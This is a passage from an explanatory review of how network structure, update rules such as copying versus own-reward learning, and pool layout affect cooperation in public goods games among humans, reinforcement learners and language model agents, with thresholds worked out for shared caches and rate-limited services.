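In this model, an agent's reward comes only from the group it hosts. The figures therefore can't be compared with thresholds for five overlapping groups, such as the r = 3.74 at which cooperation survives among copying agents in earlier simulations. They can be compared with the threshold above which contributing raises an agent's own one-round reward, because that threshold is r = 5 whether the reward comes from one group or five. Agents in this model cooperate at r = 3.29, well below that threshold.

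A rough calculation suggests that overlapping groups would make it harder for reciprocity to pay. Contributing to five pools loses an agent 5 − r, and each neighbour's contributions reach it through only two pools, so they are worth 2r/5. The condition for contributing becomes

r > 5/(1 + 1.6dγ).

In the one-group version, a threshold of 3.29 corresponds to a d of about 0.14. With the same d, the five-group threshold would be about 4.1, which is above the copiers' 3.74. This calculation ignores everything after the next round, and d might change, but it gives reason to doubt that Q-learners would keep their advantage over copiers in the five-group game.

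### More neighbours and hubs

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12. Their 2,500 agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma on a square lattice for two million rounds, and each could see exactly how many of its neighbours had cooperated. Cooperating cost an agent 0.1 and gave its partner 1.1, which makes the dilemma mild because the benefit is 11 times the cost. Under the rule b/c > k, selection would favour cooperation among copiers with up to ten neighbours.

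Agents cooperated most when they had three neighbours. With one neighbour, they almost always defected, cooperating only when they explored. With three, a typical spell of cooperation lasted about 6 rounds and a typical spell of defection about 15, so defection was still more common. With 12, agents cooperated for a single round before returning to defection.

Ku and colleagues attribute the decline in cooperation beyond three neighbours to information overload. An agent with 12 neighbours has 13 situations to learn about, and it rarely encounters most of them. Raising the learning rate increased cooperation when agents had many neighbours and reduced it when they had few. This supports the explanation, because a higher learning rate lets agents learn from fewer examples.

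Reciprocity may also weaken as neighbours are added, because each agent's action becomes a smaller part of what its neighbours see. Ku and colleagues did not separate this effect from overload. A further experiment could do so by giving agents with 12 neighbours the three-situation table used in the public goods study. Cooperation should recover if overload is the cause.

They also placed the agents on scale-free networks, where agents with four neighbours cooperated most and hubs hardly cooperated. Copying models usually produce the reverse, because a cooperating hub's neighbours copy it and their contributions then benefit the hub. Q-learners don't copy the hub, so this feedback is missing.

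A hub might still gain by cooperating if its neighbours reciprocated. Most of them have few links, so the hub's action is a large part of what they see. But a hub with 50 neighbours has 51 situations to learn about, so it may keep defecting because it has learned little about most of them, rather than because it lacks an incentive to cooperate.

### When the observers are also the partners

An agent gains from its neighbours' reactions only if the players who observe it also contribute to its pools. Otherwise, it influences them but gets nothing back.

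According to the review by Zheng and colleagues, *Spatial reciprocity under reinforcement learning mechanism* (Wang, Shi and Zhou, 2025) showed that reinforcement learners sustain cooperation through spatial structure only when they interact and learn in overlapping local neighbourhoods. The repeated-game argument is one possible explanation, though local learning could also help in other ways.

Copiers don't need the same overlap, since a strategy can spread to players who never return any benefit to the player they copied. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) fixed each player's partners on a square lattice, varied whom the player could copy, and found that a difference between the two neighbourhoods could increase cooperation. But it also cites an earlier lattice study in which cooperation collapsed once the neighbourhoods differed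 by more than a small amount, so the effect depends on the model even for copiers.

Cooperating learners can also form patterns other than clusters. In *Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave agents information about their neighbours' payoffs, and cooperation rose. With the right amount of information, cooperators and defectors alternated in a chessboard pattern.

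A similar pattern appears on hypergraphs, in which one link can join a whole group of players. The review by Zheng and colleagues describes a public goods game study by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which Q-learners could see what others did. As r rose relative to the group size, cooperation jumped from none to a moderate level, then to a high one. The chessboard pattern helped cause the first jump but hindered the second. Far-sighted agents that explored little were the most likely to reciprocate, which made the first jump easier.

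### How much of this is reciprocity?

Exploration alone can't explain most of the cooperation. At an exploration rate of 0.01, an agent that otherwise always defects contributes in only 0.5% of rounds. When Ku and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.7 or less without changing the exploration rate, cooperation became negligible for every number of neighbours.

This dependence on the future fits reciprocity, but cooperation fell more steeply than the incentives did. In their game, an agent gains by cooperating if this raises each neighbour's chance of cooperating by at least about 10 percentage points when the discount factor γ is 0.9, or about 13 points when it is 0.7. Harsher strategies could sustain cooperation at much lower values of γ, so agents with γ = 0.7 could still have cooperated, but they didn't learn to.

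Some of the cooperation could also come from outdated values. A Q-learner updates the value of an action only when it takes that action. Suppose an agent whose neighbours all defect values defecting at 2.0 and contributing at 1.9. Defecting now earns nothing, so with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the value of defecting falls by 1% each round. After six rounds it is 1.88, and the agent switches to contributing. At r = 3.32, the agent loses 0.34 by contributing, so the value of contributing drops to about 1.85 and the agent goes back to defecting.

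The agent has contributed for one round although no neighbour reciprocated. If its neighbours kept defecting, such attempts would die out as the value of defecting approached zero, but occasional contributions from neighbours could raise the values again. The single-round cooperation of agents with 12 neighbours looks much like this. Ku and colleagues describe those agents' behaviour as near-random and their learning as incomplete.

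Outdated values and noise are a less likely explanation for the public goods result. A higher learning rate makes the values fluctuate more, so it should have increased cooperation if fluctuations were the main cause, but Zheng and colleagues found that it reduced cooperation. Their cooperators also had more cooperating neighbours than their defectors did, as expected if agents reciprocate. However, neighbours might contribute at the same time because they are reacting to the same earlier event rather than to each other's contributions.

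Researchers could check this using the agents' random exploratory moves, which do not depend on their surroundings. They could compare what the neighbours do after a random contribution and after a random defection. The difference would estimate d directly. If it were close to zero, the agents' cooperation would not be reciprocity.

Lattice results in other games can be harder to interpret. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) studied Q-learners that knew only their own last action. Cooperation was low but never disappeared, even when the temptation to defect was high. They suggest that agents learn nobody earns anything if everyone defects. But in their version of the game, a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns 0, the same as it would earn by defecting, so cooperation may persist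 just because these agents lose nothing by it. In the public goods game, a lone contributor always loses within the dilemma range.

Conditional behaviour also doesn't prove that agents are looking ahead. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) used a form of aspiration learning with no discount factor, and it approximately reproduced when people in experiments cooperate more on a network and when they don't.

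### From tables to policy gradients

The repeated-game argument also applies to agents that don't use tables. A policy-gradient agent that credits an action with later rewards can learn that its contributions lead others to contribute. But observing neighbours isn't enough to produce cooperation, since the plain PPO agents described earlier saw their neighbours' last choices and still defected at every r below 5.

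Several differences could account for this. The PPO agents earned rewards from five groups instead of one, and they all shared one network, whereas each Q-learner had its own table. The agents also start with different policies. Because the tables begin with random values, about a quarter of the Q-learners initially contribute when most neighbours cooperate and defect when most defect. Another quarter do the opposite, but by chance some agents will have neighbours that reward contributions. A newly initialised policy network usually responds only weakly to its inputs, so d is close to zero and the gradient favours defection before reciprocity can develop. Barfuss and Meylahn leave open whether their results apply to agents whose choice probabilities change smoothly with the values, as a policy network's do.

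Reciprocity can still emerge in settings much richer than a repeated matrix game. *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (2021) trained agents that earned rewards by processing units and could also repair one another's processing centres. The agents took longer to learn to repair another's centre because doing so helped them only indirectly. One agent eventually learned that its neighbour made repairs only when its own centre was working. The study attributes this reciprocity to the graph, which structured the agents' interactions in a way that encouraged it.

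Designers can also build reciprocity into learning agents. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, created a learning algorithm that responds in kind to other agents' behaviour. When they trained these agents alongside selfish learners in five-player dilemmas, the group achieved more cooperative outcomes. The selfish agents still followed their own rewards, but their partners now responded to how they behaved.

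A similar approach could show what stops PPO agents from cooperating on the lattice. One could start them with a policy that already reciprocates, keep γ at 0.9 and train them at an r between 4.1 and 5. If they kept contributing, the agents' starting policy probably caused the earlier failures. If they learned to defect, the cause would more likely be the learning method or the shared network.

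## Do AI agents copy one another or learn alone?

The lower thresholds for cooperation on networks were derived for agents that copy their neighbours. Agents that learn from their own rewards need r to exceed the group size before they cooperate, unless they learn to reciprocate. To predict whether a network will help AI agents cooperate, we therefore need to know how they change strategy. Researchers who tested the theory on people faced the same problem, because nobody knew in advance how people would change theirs.

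### Experiments with people

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), 169 volunteers played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a 13 by 13 lattice, each against eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector. Over half the players cooperated at first, but after about 25 rounds the share had fallen to a steady low level. When the experimenters reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round, about 20% cooperated, roughly the same share as with fixed neighbours in the long run.

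In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 players play a public goods game on one of five networks, ranging from four separate cliques to a random graph. Every player had five neighbours. Contributions fell over ten rounds in much the same way on all five networks.

The largest test came from Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In that test, 625 people played on a lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on an irregular network with 2 to 16 neighbours each, according to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which reanalysed the data. The games lasted 52 rounds, and the type of network made little difference to cooperation.

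Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed 400 players in groups of 16 on small lattices. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, and players in the other ten had new ones every round. Cooperation declined in both sets of groups, with no significant difference between them.

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most such experiments had used games in which the theory predicts that network structure won't help cooperation, because the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was below the number of neighbours k. They placed people on rings, where cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points. In the laboratory, 109 students played 50 rounds with two neighbours and a b/c of 6. Cooperation stayed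 high when neighbours were fixed and declined when they were reshuffled.

They then recruited 1,163 people online for 15-round games, with b/c and k each set to 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation levelled off where b/c exceeded k and neighbours stayed the same. It kept falling where b/c was equal to or less than k, and where b/c exceeded k but neighbours changed every round.

| Experiment | Players | Neighbours (k) | b/c or equivalent | Did the network help? |
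|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 24 per session | 5 | 2.67 | No difference between networks |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 1,229 | 4, or 3.1 on average | 5.67 | No difference between networks |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2012 | 400 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Rand and colleagues | 1,272 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Yes, if b/c exceeded k |

The 1,229-player experiment doesn't fit this account, because its b/c was above k. Rand and colleagues reply that the experiment tested each network only once, and that its players were high-school students, who may have experimented more.

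Their result shows that a fixed network can stabilise cooperation among people, but not that people copy successful neighbours. Reciprocity could produce a similar threshold. Suppose, using numbers from the 169-player experiment, that a player who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.38 + 0.62x, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated. If everyone has k neighbours, a player who cooperates raises each neighbour's chance of cooperating in the next round by at most 0.62/k. Cooperating with all k neighbours costs ck and returns at most 0.62b in that round, so the player gains only if b/c exceeds about 1.6k. Counting later rounds would lower this threshold, but it would still grow in proportion to k.

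Reshuffling can't separate the two explanations, because it both breaks up clusters and ends reciprocity. Rand and colleagues argue that repetition alone cannot be enough, because cooperation still declined in earlier experiments with fixed partners. But b/c was mostly below k in those experiments, and the calculation above predicts that reciprocity would fail there too.

### How people changed their choices

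Over 70% of choices in the 169-player experiment matched what the most successful neighbour had just done. Many of these matches could occur without copying, because there were only two choices and defectors usually earned most. To test this, Grujić and colleagues kept each player's sequence of choices, shuffled the players' positions a thousand times and counted the matches again. The original rate was no higher than chance. Any estimate of how often people imitate, including the 62% mentioned earlier, needs a comparison like this.

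Most players instead behaved as what the researchers call moody conditional cooperators. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had also cooperated, but after defecting they mostly kept defecting whatever their neighbours did.

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) simulated 10,000 players who followed this measured behaviour. Cooperation settled at the same level on a lattice, a random graph and a scale-free network, and a formula that ignores the network predicted that level accurately. If every player is a moody conditional cooperator, the formula gives a cooperation level of 21%.

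The players in this simulation respond only to what their neighbours did, not to payoffs, so it can't show what would happen if cooperation became more valuable. In the ring experiments, people did respond to the value of cooperation. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 14.1% of the time when b/c was at or below k, but only 5.1% of the time when it was above.

In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) tested seven learning rules on the same set of networks, including a lattice, random and scale-free graphs, and the email contacts of 1,133 people at a university. The choice of network strongly affected the final level of cooperation under all four rules in which players compared payoffs with their neighbours, but had no effect under the other three: copying a random neighbour regardless of payoff, moving towards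 the best response, and learning from one's own rewards.

Of those three rules, learning from one's own rewards came closest to the experiments, with 30–40% cooperation on every network. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) had earlier compared the same rules in simulations where players could adjust how strongly they reacted to their neighbours. Only the reward learners settled into moody conditional cooperation like that seen in people.

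The result depends on the target with which learners compare their payoff. These learners used a target between what two defectors earn and what two cooperators earn. When the target was instead below what two defectors earn, cooperation could survive on a fixed network but not in a mixed population.

Copying may also occur but be too noisy to promote cooperation. In the 400-player data, the apparent rate of imitation was about 75%, slightly but significantly above chance, and players switched more often when the best neighbour using the other strategy was further ahead. Players also often explored, switching to a strategy that no neighbour was using. When Grujić and colleagues simulated copying with the measured amount of exploration, the lattice had no effect, even in much larger populations. Without exploration, the lattice and the mixed population behaved very differently.

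### How AI agents change

With AI agents, engineers choose how strategies change, and the choice often determines which theory applies.

**Independent training.** If each agent adjusts its weights by gradient descent on its own reward, the agents don't copy one another's strategies, so they are own-reward learners.

In population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, many models train in parallel. At intervals, the system overwrites weak models with copies of strong ones and slightly alters the copies' training settings. In one common version, each model in the bottom fifth takes the weights of a random model in the top fifth.

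Payoffs decide both which model loses its place and which one fills it, so this is neither death-birth nor birth-death updating. More importantly, every model competes with every other, so a copied policy can appear anywhere on the graph and cooperators don't build up clusters. Between copying events, the models also follow their own reward gradients. In a large population, copying and gradient learning both favour contributing only when r exceeds the group size.

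**Passing on prompts or memories.** Language model agents can change without any training by copying each other's instructions or notes. Which update rule describes this depends on who starts the exchange. An agent may review its instructions at random times and adopt a neighbour's, favouring successful neighbours. This is death-birth updating if it always discards its own instructions, and imitation updating if it may keep them. If a successful agent instead sends its instructions to a random neighbour, which must accept them, this is birth-death updating.

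**Replacement by an operator.** If an agent stops for reasons unrelated to its performance, such as a hardware fault, and the operator fills the gap with a copy of a successful neighbour, that is again death-birth updating. Operators are more likely to remove agents because they perform badly. Payoffs then act in both steps. If they matter equally in each, we can add the lattice conditions for the two steps:

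(r/5 − 1) + (7r/25 − 1) > 0, or r > 4.17.

The table applies the earlier weak-selection thresholds to these arrangements, for groups of five on a large square lattice.

| How agents change | Closest rule | r needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each trains on its own reward, without reciprocating | Own-reward learning | 5 |
| Strong agents overwrite weak ones anywhere in the population | Copying without local competition | 5 |
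| An agent replaces its prompt with a successful neighbour's | Death-birth | 3.57 |
| The same, but it may keep its own prompt | Imitation | 3.95 |
| A successful agent sends its prompt to a random neighbour | Birth-death | 5 |
| An operator replaces a failing agent with a copy of a successful neighbour | Payoffs act in both steps | 4.17 |
| An operator replaces a failing agent with a copy of a random neighbour | Payoffs affect only who dies | 5 |

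A small change in an operator's procedure can therefore matter as much as changing the graph. An operator who removes failing agents and picks their replacements at random loses the whole benefit of the lattice.

### Copying agents outside the pool

In the models discussed so far, agents copy the same neighbours they share pools with. Software agents need not. An agent might share a cache with the others on its server but copy its prompt from agents doing similar work elsewhere.

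Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak analysed this possibility in 2007 using two graphs. The interaction graph shows who plays with whom, and the replacement graph shows who can copy whom. Let each player have h partners on the interaction graph and g neighbours on the replacement graph, with l players belonging to both sets. In the two-player game with benefit b and cost c, under death-birth updating and weak selection in a large population, selection favours cooperation if

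b/c > hg/l.

This formula follows from the same reasoning as b/c > k. Copying gives a cooperator, on average, one more cooperating neighbour on the replacement graph than its rival has. That neighbour helps the cooperator only if it is also a partner, which has probability l/g. The expected gain is bl/g and the cost is ch, so b/c must exceed hg/l. The condition is again b/c > k if the graphs are identical, and no benefit is large enough if they don't overlap.

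If each of a thousand agents shares work with four partners and can copy four agents, two of whom are also its partners, b/c must exceed 4 × 4/2 = 8. This is twice the threshold when all four are its partners.

The overlap matters less in the public goods game because contributors always get something back. The random-walk method used earlier for lattices gives an approximate threshold for large random graphs:

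r* = G²/(G + 2f),

where f = l/g is the share of the agents one can copy that are also one's pool partners. With f = 1, this is the earlier threshold of G²/(G + 2). With f = 0, it is G, the same as for an own-reward learner.

| Agents it can copy | Of these, pool partners | b/c needed, two-player game | r needed, groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4.17 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 4.17 |
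| 100 | 4 | 100 | 4.92 |
| 4 | 0 | None is enough | 5 |

A prompt library open to every agent removes nearly all the advantage of sharing pools locally, even if agents copy only the most successful entries.

The calculation assumes weak selection and treats pool partners outside the replacement neighbourhood as strangers, which is too pessimistic if they are only two copying steps away. The interaction and replacement graphs already differ slightly in ordinary lattice models. *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* points out that players in these models usually copy fewer people than they play with. On the square lattice, an agent can copy four others, but its income depends on twelve.

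### Copying successful teams

Operators often find it easier to measure how well a team did than how much each member contributed. *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared copying based on group payoffs with copying based on individual payoffs. Each agent belonged to several groups and played a public goods game in each. Under the group-based rule, an updating agent chose one of its groups, favouring those with high average payoffs, and copied a random member. Under the individual-based rule, it chose one of its groups at random and copied a member, favouring those with high payoffs.

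Suppose each agent belongs to k groups of size G, any two agents share at most one group, and the population is large. Under weak selection, the approximate threshold for r is Gk/(k + G − 1) with the group-based rule and G with the individual-based one. If each agent belongs to two groups of four, r must exceed 1.6 under the first rule and 4 under the second. If agents weigh both group and individual success, the threshold is about 3.1.

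Within each group, defectors earn more than cooperators, but groups with more cooperators earn more on average. Cooperators therefore benefit when agents choose a successful group and then copy one of its members without considering individual payoffs, since choosing the member by payoff would favour defectors. The advantage disappears if everybody belongs to one group, because there is no other group to compare it with.

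Wang and colleagues found the same ranking in 24 real populations, including co-authors, email contacts and politicians who worked together. Copying agents from the highest-ranked teams may therefore help an operator support cooperation where copying the highest-ranked individual agents would not.

They also asked language models from six families which rule they preferred. On average, the models chose the rule that combined group and individual success, and they slightly preferred individual success to group success when choosing between those two. These are stated preferences about abstract rules, so they may not predict how agents choose whom to copy during a task.

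### Agents that copy and also learn

Many systems will combine copying with individual learning, and the two can favour opposite behaviour. At r = 4, death-birth copying on the lattice favours contributing, but an agent's own gradient favours defecting. The outcome then depends on how often each process acts. The policy-gradient agent described earlier goes from contributing half the time to about 1% of the time in roughly 1,080 adjustments. If agents copy one another only once every thousand adjustments, almost all of them will already be defecting when they first copy, leaving few cooperators to imitate. Copying every few adjustments would have a better chance of sustaining cooperation.

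In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, de Curtò and de Zarzà combined copying by the Fermi rule, reinforcement from an agent's own payoffs and advice from a language model. Forty agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 50 steps on three kinds of network. Cooperation peaked at 80%, compared with 55% with the language model alone. After the experimenters forced 15% of agents to defect at step 30, the combined system recovered within eight steps, while the version using only the language model showed no response.

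It isn't clear how much of this came from copying, because the comparison removed copying and reinforcement together. Network reciprocity is probably not the main cause, since it is expected to sustain cooperation only when b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours. Agents had six neighbours on average in the small-world network, where cooperation was highest, but the general version of b/c that Rand and colleagues apply to such games is only 2.3 for the payoffs used. Removing copying and reinforcement separately would show how much copying contributed.

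Agents may also copy a neighbour without checking whether it is doing well, for example by adopting whatever notes it has left. In *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation*, Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014) mixed this random copying with copying the most successful neighbour, in simulated networks of 3,000 players that did not learn on their own. In one setting with a weak incentive to defect, a little random copying slightly increased cooperation, but more reduced it towards zero.

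*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, placed 50 GPT-4o agents on several networks, where they played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their strategies were written as prompts in English, French or Hindi, and these prompts evolved by replicating and mutating over 100 generations.

Cooperation lasted on every network and was highest on scale-free ones. It fluctuated widely on the complete graph and the star, the only networks where more cooperative agents did not tend to have higher fitness. This agrees with the theory for two-player games between players who copy one another, in which neither graph supports cooperation. Cooperation on the star may fluctuate because, if a leaf can copy only the hub, one change to the hub's prompt can spread to all 49 leaves.

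But cooperation also persisted on the complete graph, which suggests that something besides network structure supported it. Because the game was repeated, a prompt could tell an agent to reciprocate, and GPT-4o may tend to cooperate under many prompts. Language also mattered, with Hindi prompts drifting towards defection and French prompts producing the most volatile networks. A run in which prompts mutate but replicate regardless of payoff would show how much selection adds.

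### Finding out which rule applies

Experimenters working with people had to infer who copied whom, but operators of AI agents can log every transfer of weights, prompts or memories, with its source, its recipient and both agents' recent rewards. If the log is empty, the agents don't copy one another, though they may still react to each other. Otherwise, operators can build the replacement graph from the log and compare it with the list of shared pools to calculate the overlap f.

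The same records can show how payoffs influence copying. Under death-birth updating, the source's reward should predict a transfer, but the recipient's should not. If agents with low rewards are more likely to receive a copy, payoffs also affect who gets replaced, which raises the threshold. If neither reward matters, agents are copying at random. An operator should also check whether a team's average reward predicts transfers better than an individual's does.

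Some copying may leave no record, for example when an agent reads a neighbour's output and adopts its approach. The shuffle test used with people can help detect such copying. Researchers keep each agent's sequence of actions, randomly reassign agents to positions on the graph, and check whether real neighbours match each other more than shuffled ones do. They should shuffle AI agents only with others that run the same model with similar instructions. Otherwise, neighbours may look like copiers just because an operator put identical agents next to each other.

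Clusters of cooperators are weaker evidence of copying, because agents can form them without it. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a lattice, using a reward that combined game payoffs with each agent's own reputation for cooperating. The agents never copied each other but still formed clusters, with less regular edges than those of copiers.

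An experiment can separate copying from reciprocity more directly. Suri and Watts filled some positions with computer players that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. Their human neighbours contributed more next to a full contributor and less next to a free-rider, although the game never showed them their neighbours' earnings, so they were reacting to contributions rather than copying high earners. An operator could place similar computer players among AI agents and also vary the rewards these players report while keeping their actions fixed. Agents that copy success would respond to the reported rewards, unlike agents that only reciprocate, which would respond to the actions.

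Operators should measure how often an agent changes strategy when all its neighbours agree with it. Such changes break up clusters even if every other change is a copy. Rand and colleagues calculated that an exploration rate of 5.1% raises the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbours, and from 4 to 4.99 with four. Among AI agents, mutated prompts, random sampling of actions and continued individual training would all add to the exploration rate.

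## Is the shared resource many local pools or one common pool?

On a lattice, cooperators do well because they contribute to pools that distant defectors can't use. If all N agents share a single pool, each contribution benefits everyone equally and this advantage disappears, no matter how the agents are connected.

### One pool for everyone

When all agents share a single pool, they all receive the same share, so a cooperator who contributes 1 earns exactly 1 less than any defector. A graph may still determine who copies whom, and cooperators may still cluster on it, but a cooperator inside a cluster gets the same share of the pool as a defector far from it.

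This puts cooperators at a disadvantage wherever they are, under any rule by which agents copy individuals according to payoff. A single cooperator's chance of taking over therefore stays below 1/N on every graph and at every r. With one pool, Wang and Su's result for complete graphs holds even if each agent can copy only two others.

An agent that learns only from its own reward gets back r/N of each contribution it makes, so it contributes only if r exceeds N. Reciprocity could lower that threshold, but a large pool would still need a much higher r than a small one. Suppose each agent's chance of contributing rises by 0.62 times any increase in the share of others who contributed. One contribution then leads, on average, to 0.62 extra contributions in the next round, whatever the size of the pool. Counting only the current round and the next, with a discount factor of 0.9, contributing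 raises the agent's total reward when r exceeds 0.64N, which is 3.2 in a pool of five and 64 in a pool of 100.

### A cache for 100 agents

Suppose 100 agents maintain the cache of checked results described earlier. Checking a result takes an agent 1 unit of processor time and saves the cache's users r units in total, divided equally among them. In one layout, all 100 agents share a single cache. In the other, they are arranged on a 10 by 10 lattice with opposite edges joined, and each agent hosts a cache for itself and its four neighbours. The table gives the r needed for cooperation in each layout, using Wang and Szolnoki's weak-selection formulas for the copiers in pools of five.

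| How agents change | One pool of 100 | Overlapping pools of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth copying | None is enough | 3.77 |
| Imitation | None is enough | 4.15 |
| Birth-death copying or pairwise comparison | None is enough | 5.21 |
| Learning from own reward | 100 | 5 |

At r = 4.5, death-birth copying favours contributing to the local caches, although an agent loses 0.1 on every unit it contributes, compared with 0.955 in the single cache. At r = 150, an agent gains 0.5 on every unit it contributes to the single cache, so agents that learn from their own rewards all contribute and earn 149 each. Agents that copy others still see defectors earning 1 more than cooperators. If they copy strictly by payoff, defection spreads until the cache is empty and everyone earns 0.

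This comparison uses the same r for both layouts. Suppose instead that each entry is worth b to every agent that can read it. Agents that learn from their own rewards then contribute when b exceeds 1, in either layout. Death-birth copying favours contributing to local caches when b exceeds 0.75 (r is 5b there), but it never favours contributing to the single cache.

However, splitting the cache wastes most of its potential value. If b = 0.9 and every agent contributes 1 unit, each agent earns 89 from a single cache but 3.5 if each divides its unit among five local caches. Local caches are therefore worthwhile only if agents would otherwise contribute very little to the common one.

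### Goods that leak to neighbours

Many goods spread beyond a small group but don't reach everyone equally. Yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell, and much of the digested sugar drifts to other cells. *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods* (Allen, Gore and Nowak, 2013) models this leakage. Each unit of the good starts at its producer and moves at random between neighbouring cells, taking λ steps on average before a cell uses it.

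Let φ₀ be the fraction of the good that the producer uses itself and φ₁ the average fraction that each neighbour uses. If the good is worth b in total and costs c to produce, death-birth updating favours production in a large population when

b/c > 1/(φ₀ + φ₁).

An own-reward learner counts only its own share, so it needs b/c to exceed 1/φ₀. The table shows both conditions for a large square lattice with four neighbours per cell, and the threshold for copiers in a freely mixing population.

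| Average steps (λ) | Mixed population, copying | Lattice, death-birth copying | Lattice, own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.64 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.66 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.49 | 7.44 |

The further the good travels, the more valuable it must be for cooperation to succeed. Allen and colleagues estimate that λ is about 3 for sugar in a dense yeast colony. Their model may explain why two experiments with bacteria gave different results. Both thickened the medium to restrict the cells' movement. This helped cooperators in the experiment where it also slowed the spread of the good, but had no effect in the one where the good still spread widely.

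Waste also raises the threshold. If half the good decays before any cell can use it, the benefit stays closer to the producer, but the loss of value outweighs that advantage. For a good that would otherwise have λ = 3, the lattice threshold for copiers rises from 2.66 to 3.83. Cache entries that go out of date before anyone reads them would have the same effect.

The rule holds for other ways of dividing a good, provided every position on the graph is alike. With overlapping pools of five, a contributor gets back 0.2 of the value it creates and each neighbour gets 0.08, which gives the familiar threshold of 1/0.28, or 3.57. For a population of N, the random-walk method used earlier for lattices changes the condition to

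b/c > (N − 2) / [N(φ₀ + φ₁) − 2].

With 100 agents in pools of five, this gives 98/26, or 3.77. With one common pool, φ₀ and φ₁ are both 1/100, so the denominator is zero and no benefit is large enough.

The same formula covers caches that are only partly local. Suppose a share q of each entry's value goes to the pools of five and the rest is spread equally over all 100 agents. The death-birth threshold for r is then 3.77/q. If half the value stays local, the threshold is 7.5, compared with 9.5 for own-reward learners. If a tenth stays local, it is 38, compared with 34. Copiers need a lower r than own-reward learners only if more than about 13% of the value stays local.

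### Contribution or congestion?

Much of the infrastructure that AI agents share, including processors, bandwidth and call allowances, is a common-pool resource that they can overuse, not a public good that they must supply. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes cloud customers competing for limited GPU memory, where each one's hoarding delays the others. In a single-machine example from *ToolSched* (2026), agents in separate containers don't know about each other, so an agent whose command fails for lack of resources may keep retrying and make the shortage worse.

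How the service handles excess requests determines whether an agent gains by overusing it. In the earlier example of ten agents sharing 1,000 calls a minute, suppose the service accepts 1,000 requests at random and refuses the rest. If nine agents send 100 requests and one sends 300, that one gets 250 calls and the others get 83 each. If all ten send 300, each gets 100, the same as if all had sent 100. As long as an agent loses nothing when a request is refused, it does better by sending more, so the agents face a dilemma much like the public goods game.

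If overload instead hurts everyone who made a request, an agent's best choice depends on what the others do. Economists usually model this case with the El Farol game. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the original version, in which N people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if attendance stays below a limit. They can't coordinate in advance, so they must guess this week's attendance from past weeks.

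In such congestion games, agents do better when they choose what few others choose. Copying a successful neighbour can therefore fail, because if everybody goes to the bar after a quiet night, it will be crowded.

### Language model agents with limited capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language model agents play a game of this kind for 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, an agent either requested one unit of a resource with capacity C or held back. It earned +1 if it requested and total requests were at most C, or if it held back and they exceeded C. Otherwise it earned −1. The agents knew N, C and recent demand but could not communicate.

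The benchmark was a group of agents that each request at random with probability C/N, so that average demand equals capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, each agent requests half the time, which causes overload in 31.25% of rounds. Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, caused overload in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%. All of these models are now out of date. The researchers also warn that the two sets of runs may have differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the experiment added randomness.

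Coin-flipping is a hard benchmark to match for agents told to maximise their own payoff. If the other three agents flip coins, an agent that always requests wins half its rounds, while one that always holds back wins only an eighth. Each agent therefore has a reason to request more often, until all of them request about 65% of the time and overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that overload rate, so only the larger ones clearly did worse than self-interested agents that request at random 65% of the time.

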